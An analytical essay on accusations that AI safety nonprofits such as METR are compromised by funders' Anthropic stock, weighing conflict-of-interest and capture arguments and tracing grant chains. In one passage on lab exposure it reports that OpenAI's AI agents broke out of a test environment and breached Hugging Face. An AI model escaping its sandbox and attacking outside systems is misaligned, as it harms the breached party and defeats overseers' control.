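# Charges that AI safety groups are captured by the AI industry through stock holdings

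## What critics mean when they call a safety group captured

The bluntest charge is that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, cannot honestly judge the AI company Anthropic's models because METR's funders depend on money that grows when Anthropic's stock rises. Bass (2026), a commentator on X, made roughly this charge in September 2026 and asked Congress to investigate. Other critics have made related charges against the wider set of nonprofits that study the risks of AI. They tend to use "capture" for quite different accusations. The differences matter because a fact that supports one accusation can count against another.

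### The companies and the money

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are frontier labs, meaning companies that develop the most capable AI models. A safety group is a nonprofit that researches, evaluates or campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. Most safety groups have little to sell, so they depend largely on grants, and the dispute is about where the grants come from.

Equity is an ownership share in a company, and its value rises and falls with the company's performance. A private company's shares are hard to sell. An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the general public. It gives the shares a daily market price and lets earlier holders sell theirs, usually after a waiting period. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's market value closed the first day at about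 $1.76 trillion and had fallen closer to $1 trillion nine days later. Stock or other property whose value depends on the fortunes of AI companies can be called AI-linked assets, and Anthropic stock is the main example.

Such assets can be set aside for charity in an endowment, a private foundation or a donor-advised fund. An endowment is a pool of investments that a nonprofit keeps and uses to fund part of its work. A private foundation is a charity usually funded by a single family or company. In the United States it must pay out roughly 5% of its assets a year and file a public tax return that lists its investments. A donor-advised fund is an account at a larger charity. The donor gives up legal ownership of the contributed assets and takes the tax deduction at once, but continues to advise on where the grants should go. The charity does not have to publish what each account holds, so outsiders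 can often trace stock in a foundation but usually cannot trace it in a donor-advised fund.

### Conflict of interest, and what capture adds

Dennis Thompson, a political theorist at Harvard, gave a standard account of conflict of interest in a 1993 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. A professional's primary interest is whatever the job exists to serve, such as a patient's health, the validity of a study or, for an AI safety group, an accurate picture of how dangerous a model is. Professionals also have secondary interests, the most familiar being money. A conflict of interest exists when circumstances create a risk that a secondary interest will sway a judgment, whether or not it does. Thompson did not think secondary interests were wrong in themselves (people need salaries), but he worried about how much weight they carry in a particular decision.

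Since the definition concerns circumstances, a conflict can exist without bias. A judge who owns shares in a company steps aside when somebody sues it, even if she would have ruled fairly. Thompson thought rules about conflicts make sense in large part because motives are hard to observe, and a rule about circumstances can be applied without knowing them. He also thought a conflict is worse when the money is more likely to influence the judgment, or when a bad judgment would do more harm.

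Critics who call a safety group captured are making a claim about its conduct. The economist George Stigler argued in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) that industries, as a rule, obtain the regulation they live under, and that it works mainly for their benefit. An industry may, for example, want rules that keep new competitors out. Stigler tested his theory on occupational licensing and on state weight limits for trucks, which could protect railroads from trucking competition.

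Stigler was writing about governments. A safety group has no legal power over anyone, so calling one captured stretches the term. In this looser sense, a captured group is meant to serve the public but in fact serves the industry it oversees or criticizes. Financial records are enough to establish a conflict of interest, but to establish capture, a critic has to show that the group's output serves the industry. A critic who also blames the stock has to show that the group would have said something different without it. A group might side with a lab because it finds the lab's arguments convincing, and even if that is a serious mistake, money need not have caused it.

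### Version 1: the stock makes groups lenient

The most familiar charge is that a group goes easy on the lab whose stock supports it. Bass makes this argument about METR. In his account, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, put Anthropic stock (worth billions of dollars, by Bass's figures) into Good Ventures, a private foundation that funds much of the safety field, including organizations that fund METR. If Anthropic failed, those organizations would shrink or close, so METR and everyone building a career in the network around it cannot risk hurting Anthropic. Bass concludes that the evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll. By his own account, though, the money reaches METR indirectly, from an investor's shares to a foundation, then to other organizations, and then to METR. At each step, somebody would have to care about Anthropic's share price and act on it.

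Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, reaches a similar conclusion from nearly opposite beliefs. Bass regards warnings of AI catastrophe as propaganda, whereas Miller thinks they are right and that Anthropic is as reckless as its rivals. In an online comment before the IPO, Miller predicted that the donations expected to follow it would go overwhelmingly to technical research inside or alongside AI companies. He expected the recipients to avoid making trouble for the companies or calling for a halt, and to supply "safety-washing" (a term modeled on "greenwashing"), a reputation for caution that doesn't stop a company from doing anything it wants to do.

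Part of Miller's argument is about whether alignment research works, and has little to do with stock. Miller doubts that anyone can reliably align a superintelligent system with human goals, and holds that research aimed at doing so gives false comfort. Someone who thinks the research works could see the same grants as paying for something useful. The writer whose post Miller was commenting on took a roughly middle position, agreeing that the money would favor technical work over political advocacy but considering the research worth pursuing anyway. The accusation of safety-washing therefore depends on which work reduces the danger, and financial records can't settle that.

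### Version 2: the stock makes groups exaggerate the danger

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then President Trump's AI adviser, made the best-known accusation of the opposite kind. On 14 October 2025 he wrote on X that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also said the company was principally responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

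The accusation rests on Stigler's point about entry. In this account, frightened lawmakers pass safety rules that a company with thousands of employees can afford to follow and a startup cannot. Potential rivals give up, and the established lab becomes more valuable, so the alarm would be a commercial tactic. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, called this accusation a convenient line for people who want AI development to go faster.

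Sacks was answering an essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark about his own fears of the technology. Clark called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, and said that the company agreed with the administration in many areas. Zeff (2025), in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, had heard Clark deliver the essay as a speech and thought it sincere, and added that a sophisticated strategy would probably not involve making an enemy of the federal government. That objection seems weak, since the rules Sacks complained about came from the states. SB 53, the California law that Anthropic alone among the major labs had endorsed, provides a stronger one. Its safety reporting requirements fall on large AI companies such as Anthropic, so anyone who makes this version of the charge needs to explain how the burden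 reaches smaller firms.

Sacks later changed the claim. In April 2026, after leaving his White House post, he allowed that Anthropic's motives might be ideological. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy site, reported that he still called the result a form of regulatory capture, because rules of this kind help big companies and put up barriers that newcomers cannot cross. Capture in this later sense depends only on the policy's effects. The charge would apply equally to a campaigner who owned no stock, so it is a criticism of the policy to which the holdings are irrelevant. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has disputed the policy point too. Fortune (2026) reported his view that Silicon Valley libertarians tend to see all regulation as leading to capture, while people outside that circle see it as a restraint on corporate power, and that both oversimplify.

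Sacks accused a company, and Bass tries to extend the accusation to nonprofits by connecting them to that company. He says that the funders behind METR also fund the Tarbell Center, which supports journalism about AI, so the same pool of Anthropic money pays first for journalism that raises the alarm and then for the evaluators who respond to it. He argues that this pool grows as Anthropic grows, and that the warnings get louder whatever the facts are.

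Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, drew a milder version of the connection the same month. Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* recounts his criticism of people close to Anthropic and OpenAI for funding outside groups that campaign for stricter rules. He thinks this could hand an oligopoly control of AI policy. Lonsdale himself invests in Anthropic. If he is right that such rules would entrench the company, then opposing them looks like a statement against interest, meaning a public position that would, if acted on, lower the value of assets the speaker or the speaker's funder holds. But he has many other technology investments, so it is hard to say where his interest lies on balance. Sacks built his career on backing startups, which he says regulation hurts. By Thompson's definition, he may also have a conflict, depending on what he still owned while he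 advised the president.

Accusers disagree about whose money is supposed to have corrupted safety groups. In the week of Sacks's post, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, defended the company's subpoenas to safety nonprofits that had criticized it. Zeff reports that OpenAI had demanded communications about Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, so the suspected backers were these two rivals, not Anthropic. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a safety nonprofit that got no subpoena, replied that much of the safety community is also quite critical of Musk's AI company.

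### Why the first two versions predict opposite behavior

If stock makes safety groups lenient, groups with financial exposure to Anthropic should play down the danger of its models and resist rules that would slow it. If stock makes them exaggerate, the same groups should play up the danger and ask for more rules. A frightening report on an Anthropic model is therefore evidence against leniency and, weakly, for exaggeration, while a reassuring report is evidence against exaggeration and, weakly, for leniency. If a critic switches between the two charges to fit each new report, no report can count as evidence against the accusation.

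Critics can hold both versions consistently only by making a more specific claim, such as that exposed groups are alarmed about AI in general but gentle about Anthropic. Such groups might favor rules that Anthropic can easily meet and its competitors cannot, while opposing anything that would seriously constrain Anthropic, such as a halt to training new models. They would also be harsher on OpenAI than on Anthropic for the same conduct. Bass seems to have something like this in mind, with soft evaluators and loud journalists funded by one fortune. Because this claim could turn out to be wrong in several places, it is riskier and more useful than either version alone.

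### Version 3: funders select which groups survive

Funding can change a field without changing anyone's mind. Suppose a hundred groups hold the full range of opinions about Anthropic, and donors who own its stock support the ones they find sensible. After some years, the friendlier groups have large staffs and the hostile ones have closed, even though every remaining researcher has been sincere throughout.

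"EA as a Moloch Nobody Chose", a March 2026 essay by a writer who signs as Amrit, makes this case at length. EA is effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. "Moloch" is the blogger Scott Alexander's name for a situation in which individually reasonable choices add up to a result that nobody wanted. According to the essay, effective altruists decided that AI safety was a top priority, and some of them joined AI companies. The companies became enormously valuable, and the employees became rich. Their donations now flow back to the movement's organizations, including those that evaluate the companies. The essay argues that, even without instructions from donors, groups whose work is compatible with Anthropic's continued operation are better placed to receive the money than groups that want the company to stop, such as the protest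 organization PauseAI.

Amrit argues that selection can work even though thousands of Anthropic employees will not all give alike and some may well fund the company's critics. It needs only enough agreement to tilt the total, and colleagues who share an employer, a social circle, a set of donation advisers and a financial stake will probably agree enough. *Possible Anthropic billionaires*, a discussion thread among effective altruists, asked how to keep donors with correlated opinions, probably favorable to Anthropic, from distorting what the community believes. One reader of Amrit's essay added that selection begins at hiring, since people who join Anthropic already believe in its approach.

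Amrit admits that the weakest step in the argument is the one from "donors fund what they believe in" to "capture". The essay fills this gap by defining capture as beginning once funding erodes a group's capacity to produce findings that threaten its funder, even if no such finding has yet come up. That erosion may be worth worrying about. By the definitions above, though, a weakness that has not yet affected a group's findings is a conflict of interest, and calling it capture treats a risk as if it had already happened.

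The essay is stronger when it makes predictions. If the worry is sound, money from Anthropic equity should exceed 40% of safety nonprofits' funding within five years, and groups that have recommended binding limits on frontier labs should have grown more slowly than the field as a whole. Amrit will accept having been wrong if more than half of the money comes from outside the industry and the groups' findings have led to binding constraints on Anthropic. Reading any one group's reports more closely would not test these predictions about budgets, because funding can affect which groups grow without changing any group's opinions.

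### Version 4: honest groups still cannot count as independent

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve research organizations, including METR, that wants frontier labs to admit independent evaluators. The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman mapped the links around these evaluators and describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move freely among all of them. He does not accuse anyone of dishonesty. He applies a test from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew the full details would have materially less trust in the assessment. He also asks readers to imagine the same arrangement with oil companies in place of AI labs, and expects they would not call it independent.

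A group's good conduct does not rebut this version of the charge. An evaluator could publish ten damning reports and still fail the test, because the test concerns what the public can reasonably rely on. Bak-Coleman says he expects to hear about donors who have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and former lab employees who have sold their shares, but that such examples miss the point about structure.

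His argument also covers ties that would remain even if foundations sold all their stock. In a follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he describes an assessment of Anthropic, made shortly before the IPO, in which one evaluator was in talks with the company about a job. The forum's checklist covered only simultaneous employment, so the recorded answer was "No".

This is the easiest of the four versions to establish, since critics need only show that the ties exist and judge how a reasonable person would see them. It also proves the least, because even if true, it shows only that a report deserves a second opinion, not whether the report is wrong.

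### Three ways a group can be exposed

"Holding stock" covers several relationships. A group has direct exposure if it owns AI-linked assets itself, such as donated shares kept in its endowment. It has indirect exposure if its funder owns such assets, because the group's future funding may depend on their value. It has prospective exposure if it hopes for gifts from people who hold frontier-lab stock but have not yet given.

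In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they are evaluating, or depend on it financially or operationally. The equity rule clearly covers groups that own shares. The dependence rule is harder to apply to a group that owns no shares but whose largest funder owns many, and most of the public argument is about groups in that position.

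Any claim about a safety group's exposure to the AI industry has to specify the lab. For example, after OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and breached the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that might act against their developers. TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) points out that Redwood had received a grant of about $36.6 million from Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker that distributes most of the giving of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, so Redwood has indirect exposure to Anthropic, a competitor of the lab it was investigating. It is not obvious whether that should make Redwood harsher on OpenAI or kinder to the whole industry.

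Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, rejects the idea that Anthropic's fortunes define his organization: "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." TNW says that Coefficient's past giving came overwhelmingly from a Facebook fortune, but predicts that the next tier of money will come from equity in Anthropic and OpenAI. If so, a fall in AI stocks would shrink the budget for scrutinizing AI companies, which is a problem for the field even if no grantee softens its criticism.

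Prospective exposure is the hardest kind to identify. Almost any safety group, even one that has never received AI money, could hope for a gift from an Anthropic employee, so it is difficult to find a group that is clearly unexposed. Exposure also changes over time. Prospective exposure becomes indirect when a hoped-for donor starts funding the group. If a donor sells the shares and gives the cash, that removes the link to the share price, though the group may still want to stay on good terms with the donor.

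Whether the holdings have changed what safety groups say is a separate question from whether the accusation, which critics pushed hard in a September 2026 press campaign, has weakened the groups' policy advocacy. Each question needs its own evidence because the answers could differ. A legislator may discount an honest group after hearing about its funder's portfolio, and a group that had softened its positions might stay trusted for years if nobody investigated.

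## What financial records show about the AI stock behind safety groups

Determining whether Anthropic stock has changed what safety groups publish requires knowing who owns it, and the evidence on ownership is uneven. False statements in a tax return or a securities filing can bring legal penalties. A holder's own statement is less reliable, although people rarely invent conflicts of interest for themselves. The reliability of press reports depends on their informants, and that of critics' estimates depends on the numbers they started from. The stake at the center of the dispute belonged to Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. There is good evidence that the couple owned the stock and gave it away, but the evidence on how much it is worth and who has it now is much weaker.

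### The early investors

Anthropic's funding announcements name its first backers. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the first round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Anthropic listed Moskovitz, James McClave, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and a nonprofit called the Center for Emerging Risk Research among the other participants. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the crypto exchange FTX, led the next round. Anthropic again named Tallinn and the same nonprofit as investors, but did not list Moskovitz. Neither announcement gives the amount each investor put in.

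The FTX stake is no longer tied to philanthropy. Fortune (2025) reported that FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic and that the stake later sold for $884 million, which went toward repaying FTX's customers.

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement for its IPO, on 26 October. Securities rules require such a filing to list the holdings of directors, top executives and anyone who owns more than 5% of a class of voting stock. Even the largest public estimate puts the Moskovitz stake at less than 1% of the company, so the ownership table could omit the stake even if it exists.

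### What Moskovitz and Tuna gave up

The best public account of Moskovitz and Tuna's Anthropic stake is a New York Times report from the day of the IPO, which Jacobine (2026) reproduces in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. The couple transferred their stock to a nonprofit in early 2025. Their spokesman, Mike Levine, said they did so to avoid profiting personally from selling it on the public market, but he declined to name the nonprofit. The newspaper said only that the stake would now be worth billions of dollars.

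This statement comes from an interested party, but inventing it would be foolish because the recipient's tax filings could expose it. It seems fair to treat the transfer as shown. A completed gift to a charity is irrevocable, so Moskovitz and Tuna cannot take the shares back or spend the proceeds on themselves, and they get no richer if Anthropic's share price doubles. This refutes the crudest version of the charge, that the field's biggest funder protects his own fortune by paying for lenient evaluators.

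However, the gift ties the charity's budget to the share price. If a private foundation owned $500 million of Anthropic stock in early 2025, as Kevin Bass says, the 5% payout rule would require about $25 million a year in grants and related spending for those shares. If they rose to $7.7 billion, Bass's later figure, the requirement would rise to $385 million a year. A grantee hoping for a renewal would have reason to welcome the rise, even though no individual receives the gain.

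The donors may also have kept much of the control over the stock. Good Ventures, the couple's private foundation, is the obvious candidate for the unnamed nonprofit. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*, a page of data from the foundation's tax returns, lists Tuna as president and Moskovitz as secretary and treasurer, and they hold two of the three board seats. If the stock went there, they still decide when to sell it and which causes the money supports. Moskovitz was also once a nonvoting observer on Anthropic's board, although he now says publicly that the company should slow down. He might still care whether the investment looks wise, even after giving the shares away.

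### Testing the $7.7 billion figure

Bass called his September post an audit of Anthropic's finances. He said Good Ventures holds more than $7.7 billion of Anthropic stock, up from $500 million about 16 months earlier, and that this stock makes up most of the foundation's portfolio. The text of the post gives no share count. Bass promised evidence and code in a follow-up.

The most recent tax return for Good Ventures on ProPublica's page, a Form 990-PF, can neither confirm nor refute Bass's figure. It covers the year that ended in June 2024 and puts the foundation's total assets at $7.94 billion, but Moskovitz and Tuna did not give their Anthropic stock away until early 2025, at least six months after that year ended.

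The return for the year to June 2025, which came due in May 2026 with the usual extension, would be far more useful. Kindora, a grants database, lists a $31.25 million Good Ventures grant dated 2025, which may mean a newer filing is already available. Good Ventures Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation* for the year to June 2023 reports $2.41 billion in corporate stock and $2.34 billion in "other" investments, with an attached schedule for each. Private foundations also have to name their large donors and describe any property those donors gave, so a gift of Anthropic shares should be visible.

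Even the right return would not show $7.7 billion, because it would value the shares as of 30 June 2025. Anthropic's latest funding round before then, in March, had valued the whole company at $61.5 billion. Bass's two figures imply that he multiplied the mid-2025 value by roughly 15 to get a 2026 value, which looks about right. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, valued each founder's 240 million or so shares at $14 billion in October, which implies a company worth about $1 trillion, or 16 times the March 2025 valuation. An early holder's stake should grow a little more slowly than the company, since new share issues dilute it.

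If the couple's stake was worth $500 million in early 2025, $7.7 billion is a reasonable estimate of its value by mid-2026, but the starting figure still needs a document to support it. Tax data also show that Good Ventures had net assets of $7.76 billion in June 2024, before the transfer, so "more than $7.7 billion" could describe that total too. The growth rate fits well enough that the match is probably a coincidence, but anyone checking Bass's work would want to rule out a mix-up between the value of the stake and the foundation's net assets.

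Whether Anthropic stock makes up most of the portfolio depends on how much the other investments are now worth. If the foundation still had $7.94 billion in other investments, $7.7 billion of Anthropic stock would be 49% of the total. Bass would be right if those other investments had declined modestly.

All of this assumes that Good Ventures holds the stock, which is the least supported part of Bass's claim. If it does, the foundation's tax return will eventually show it, and Levine's refusal to say so only delayed the disclosure. That is a slight reason to suspect another kind of recipient, such as a charity that runs donor-advised funds, but spokesmen decline to answer questions for many reasons.

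Good Ventures may also hold AI-linked assets other than Anthropic stock. Its 2023 return lists Value Aligned Research Advisors, a Princeton investment firm that focuses on AI, as a contractor. The listing doesn't establish what the firm bought or for whom.

### Tallinn, and nonprofits that own stock themselves

Tallinn's position is better documented in one respect, because he described it himself in an online discussion of Anthropic's early investors. He gave his policy as, roughly, "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety", and added that the volume of his giving is correlated with his net worth. Much of that giving follows the recommendations of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has a panel of evaluators assess applications from nonprofits and then advises Tallinn and other donors on what to fund. By his own account, therefore, the groups he funds are indirectly exposed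 to the value of his AI investments.

Anthropic's announcements don't give the size of Tallinn's stake. When he explained limits on his giving, he mentioned liquidity and crypto prices, which suggests that his grants depended at least partly on crypto before the IPO. His Anthropic shares may matter more to his giving now that they have a market price.

In the same discussion, Tallinn said in passing that his policy was "empirically" similar to those of Moskovitz and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a safety group he helped found. If so, FLI directly owns AI-linked assets. Tallinn was in a position to know, so FLI has probably held such investments. But he didn't say which companies, how much or when. His remark would be true if FLI owned shares in Google and a chipmaker, so it isn't evidence that FLI owns Anthropic stock. Most nonprofits file the ordinary Form 990, which reports investments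 in broad categories, so a tax return may not show which stocks FLI owns.

The clearest case of a nonprofit buying frontier-lab stock, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, has attracted much less attention. This Swiss organization took part in both of Anthropic's early funding rounds, changed its name to Polaris Ventures in 2022, and now operates as Macroscopic Ventures. It works on AI risk among other causes, mostly by making grants. EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* lists both rounds among the organization's past investments, which agrees with Anthropic's announcements. The entry also names the Institute for Law and AI and the Center on Long-Term Risk as grantees. Another grantee, the Cooperative AI Foundation, received a $15 million commitment in 2021, according to EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures*.

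Macroscopic had assets of around $200 million in July 2022 and gave about $30 million in grants in 2025. It now describes itself on Idealist's *Macroscopic Ventures* page as deploying up to $100 million a year in grants and investments. Its investments have probably done very well, since $100 million is half of its 2022 assets. None of these entries shows whether Anthropic shares produced those gains or whether Macroscopic still owns them.

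Few cases of direct exposure are documented beyond Macroscopic and the hint about FLI. METR and Redwood Research come up in this argument because of their funders, but nobody has shown that either owns stock in a frontier lab.

### From Anthropic stock to METR

METR became a target in September 2026 after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that frontier labs give outside evaluators such as METR the kind of access employees have. He compared the evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Two days after Bass's post, the newsletter writer SE Gyges published a more careful attack on the idea, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), which firmly argues that METR is not, partly on financial grounds.

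METR says it runs on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies, apart from free use of their models. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. Its list of other supporters includes the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and donors who follow the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendations. It also has a small contract with the European AI Office. Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving are not on the list, but it ends with "many others".

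*Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, gave METR's predecessor about $1.5 million in 2022, and that METR later diversified its donors on purpose. Gyges agrees that METR has mostly cut this direct tie, but argues that Coefficient's money still reaches it through the RAND Corporation, a large policy research institute. Together, Bass's and Gyges's claims form a chain of eight links, some much stronger than others.

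1. *Moskovitz bought Anthropic stock in 2021.* Shown, by the company's announcement.
2. *He and Tuna gave the stock to a nonprofit in early 2025.* Shown, on their spokesman's word.
3. *The nonprofit was Good Ventures.* Unsupported. Bass asserts it, Levine would not say, and the latest return on ProPublica's page is too old to help.
4. *Good Ventures pays for most of Coefficient's grants.* Shown. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* explains that Coefficient began as a vehicle for giving away Good Ventures' money. (Coefficient is also Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.)
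5. *Good Ventures has funded RAND.* Shown. GrantExec's *Good Ventures Foundation*, a summary of the foundation's tax data, lists $10.5 million to RAND for general support.
6. *A RAND program gave METR $10 million.* Likely. Gyges reports it with a reference, but RAND is not among the funders that METR names.
7. *Coefficient intended that money for METR.* Unsupported. Gyges guesses that the terms left only a few plausible recipients and compares the arrangement to a shell game, but concedes "I can't prove" it.
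8. *Anthropic stock paid for it.* Unsupported, and for the RAND grant in link 5 almost certainly false.

The dates cast doubt on the last link. GrantExec labels its figures 2024, but the total assets it gives match the return for the year to June 2023. The RAND grant would then predate the stock transfer by at least a year and a half. Good Ventures also sold about $2 billion of publicly traded securities that year, and Anthropic was not publicly traded, so the grant very probably came out of the couple's Facebook fortune. Nothing shows that RAND passed this particular money on, either. The grant was for general support, which RAND could spend as it liked, so the similarity between the two amounts, $10.5 million and $10 million, does not show that one funded the other.

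The remaining claim is about the future. If Good Ventures holds the stock, a higher share price would let Coefficient give more to everyone it funds, including intermediaries that might fund METR. METR's exposure would be indirect and weak, well short of the dependence Bass describes.

METR also has a more direct link to Anthropic stock, through donors on its own list. Tallinn is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Eric Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences. Both men bought Anthropic stock in 2021, so METR probably has indirect exposure through at least one of them. However, METR's list gives no amounts, and Anthropic's announcements don't give either man's current holding, so the exposure could be a tenth of METR's budget or a negligible share.

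Bass says METR is "on Anthropic's payroll", which would ordinarily mean that Anthropic pays it. METR denies taking money from any company, and neither critic has identified a cash payment. The closest thing to one is the free tokens METR receives. Tokens are the units of text that a language model processes, and labs charge customers by the token. Gyges points out that tokens are the main product the labs sell, and estimates that METR's supply is worth millions of dollars.

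An evaluator has to run a model to test it, and if the lab charged for this, METR's donors would end up paying the lab, which would be a poor way to secure independence. But METR says it also uses the tokens for research and engineering, and to that extent they are ordinary operating support. Gyges is right that refusing cash does not make a group financially independent if it accepts something it would otherwise have to buy. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI, another organization that audits AI companies, likewise refuses their cash but accepts credits for using their models. METR has received tokens from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as well as Anthropic, so if free tokens made METR lenient, all five companies should benefit.

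Gyges's most serious objection concerns social and professional ties rather than stock. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some lab staff. In some of its early work, METR thanked Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. He has said that he has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. Gyges also says that several prominent METR employees used to work at Coefficient.

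These social and professional ties are documented, mostly by the people involved. The essay goes further and compares METR to an accountant who has lived with or dated the people under audit, but it names no example of this. Gyges also finds it strange to call this regulatory capture because, in Gyges's view, METR was never a regulator and never meaningfully independent. On this view, the main problem would remain even if METR's donors sold all their Anthropic stock.

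### Money that has not arrived yet

The largest sums in the dispute belong to Anthropic's seven founders, who have pledged to donate 80% of their wealth but have mostly not done so. Each founder has about 240 million shares, a figure Lichtenberg took from the company's IPO filing. Transformer estimated the combined pledge at $37.8 billion in early 2026, when the company was worth $380 billion. At the IPO price, the pledge was worth $112 billion, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026).

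The pledge's value moves with the market. A simple proportional estimate puts it at about $131 billion at the first day's close and roughly $75 billion nine days later, after the shares had fallen. That paper loss was several times the total Coefficient has ever given away. A safety group that had planned its growth around expected money from the founders would therefore have been exposed to the share price too.

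Employees have shares too, but most of them cannot sell or donate the bulk of their stock until the spring of 2027. Very little of the post-IPO money can therefore have influenced what safety groups published by December 2026, except through their hope of receiving it. The company is also contributing stock of its own. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that the figures Anthropic showed prospective investors included a large non-cash expense for charitable giving.

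Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced a further plan, subject to stockholder approval, to commit 5% of the company's shares, worth about $75 billion at the IPO valuation, to a new Public Benefit Fund. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises 50% above a set baseline, so the first such rise could roughly double the fund's value. Anthropic will own the fund outright and has ruled out spending its equity on lobbying or political giving. The announcement mentions donations to traditional nonprofits and help for displaced workers, but not paying for outside evaluation. If a safety group took money from the fund, Anthropic itself would be its funder, a much closer tie than any critics have documented for METR.

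The widest estimate comes from Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe. In a May 2026 essay, she put the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees at roughly $370 billion. According to TNW, she assumed donors would spend 10% of this a year, or $37 billion, and thought the annual figure could approach $100 billion if valuations doubled and donors spent faster. If donors spent 5%, the legal minimum for private foundations, the annual figure would be $18.5 billion. The $370 billion total is too broad to measure Anthropic's influence over safety groups, because it includes OpenAI's share and covers every cause the donors might choose, such as malaria or animal welfare.

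Even a small fraction would be a lot for the safety field. Transformer reported that Karnofsky has acknowledged that many Anthropic employees are socially part of the AI safety community and "could be a major source of donations" to the nonprofits that might review the company. According to the same article, Longview Philanthropy and the Astralis Foundation, which help donors fund AI safety, are likely to benefit from employees' giving. METR lists both as supporters. METR bars gifts from frontier-lab employees, but a pooled fund mixes many people's money, so METR can apply that rule only if the fund tracks whose money goes where.

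Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, describes Coefficient as a favorite of Anthropic's executives and expects it to be one of the two main vehicles for the new philanthropy, along with the OpenAI Foundation. In the interview, Alexander Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that it did not have the same personal stakes as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. The published interview includes no question about the Anthropic stock that Berger's main funders gave away.

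Berger's denial holds up well for the $7 billion that Coefficient has given away so far, since most of it was Facebook money. Coefficient's giving is on track to reach $2 billion in 2026, more than double the year before, but TNW reports that about half of the total is a one-off allocation to global health charities, so the increase is not clear evidence of Bass's feedback loop. Whether Berger's denial will still hold in five years depends on donors who have not yet decided, and he told Smith that he had "basically no idea" what they would do.

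## How AI stock could change a group's position, in theory

A share price affects what a safety group says only if someone responds to it. Critics who say Anthropic stock has corrupted the field rarely say who that person is or what they would need to know. That information can be hard to get, since outsiders can't tell which nonprofit received Moskovitz and Tuna's shares.

### Who would have to know what

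The simplest case is a group that owns the lab's shares itself. If the group campaigns for a rule that would hurt the lab, and the rule passes, its endowment shrinks. This would soften the group's position only if the people who approve its policy statements know what the endowment holds, expect the rule to lower the share price, and think their own campaign makes a real difference to whether the rule passes. The last condition is demanding. Suppose a group owns $20 million of the stock, the rule would cut the price by 30%, and the campaign raises the rule's chance of passing by one percentage point. The campaign's expected cost to the endowment is 1% of $6 million, or $60,000, which seems a poor reason for the group to abandon its purpose. An evaluator that owns the stock could expect a larger loss from publishing a damning report on a new model, because a single report might move the price.

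If a funder owns the shares, a lower price reduces what the funder can give. This happens whether or not the grantees know about the shares, but by itself it only makes the grantees smaller. For the shares to soften the grantees' criticism of AI companies, the grantees' leaders would have to know roughly how much of the funder's money is in the stock and believe that their own statements affect the price.

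The mechanism behind version 3 of the charge, the funder's selection of grantees, works even if the grantees know nothing about the portfolio. The funder only has to know what each group thinks, which is usually clear from the grant application. Whether the stock affects the selection is harder to establish. Someone who invested in Anthropic in 2021 because its approach seemed sensible will probably also like groups that approve of that approach. One belief would then explain both the shares and the grants, and selling the shares would not change which groups get funded. The stock matters only if the funder would have chosen different groups without it.

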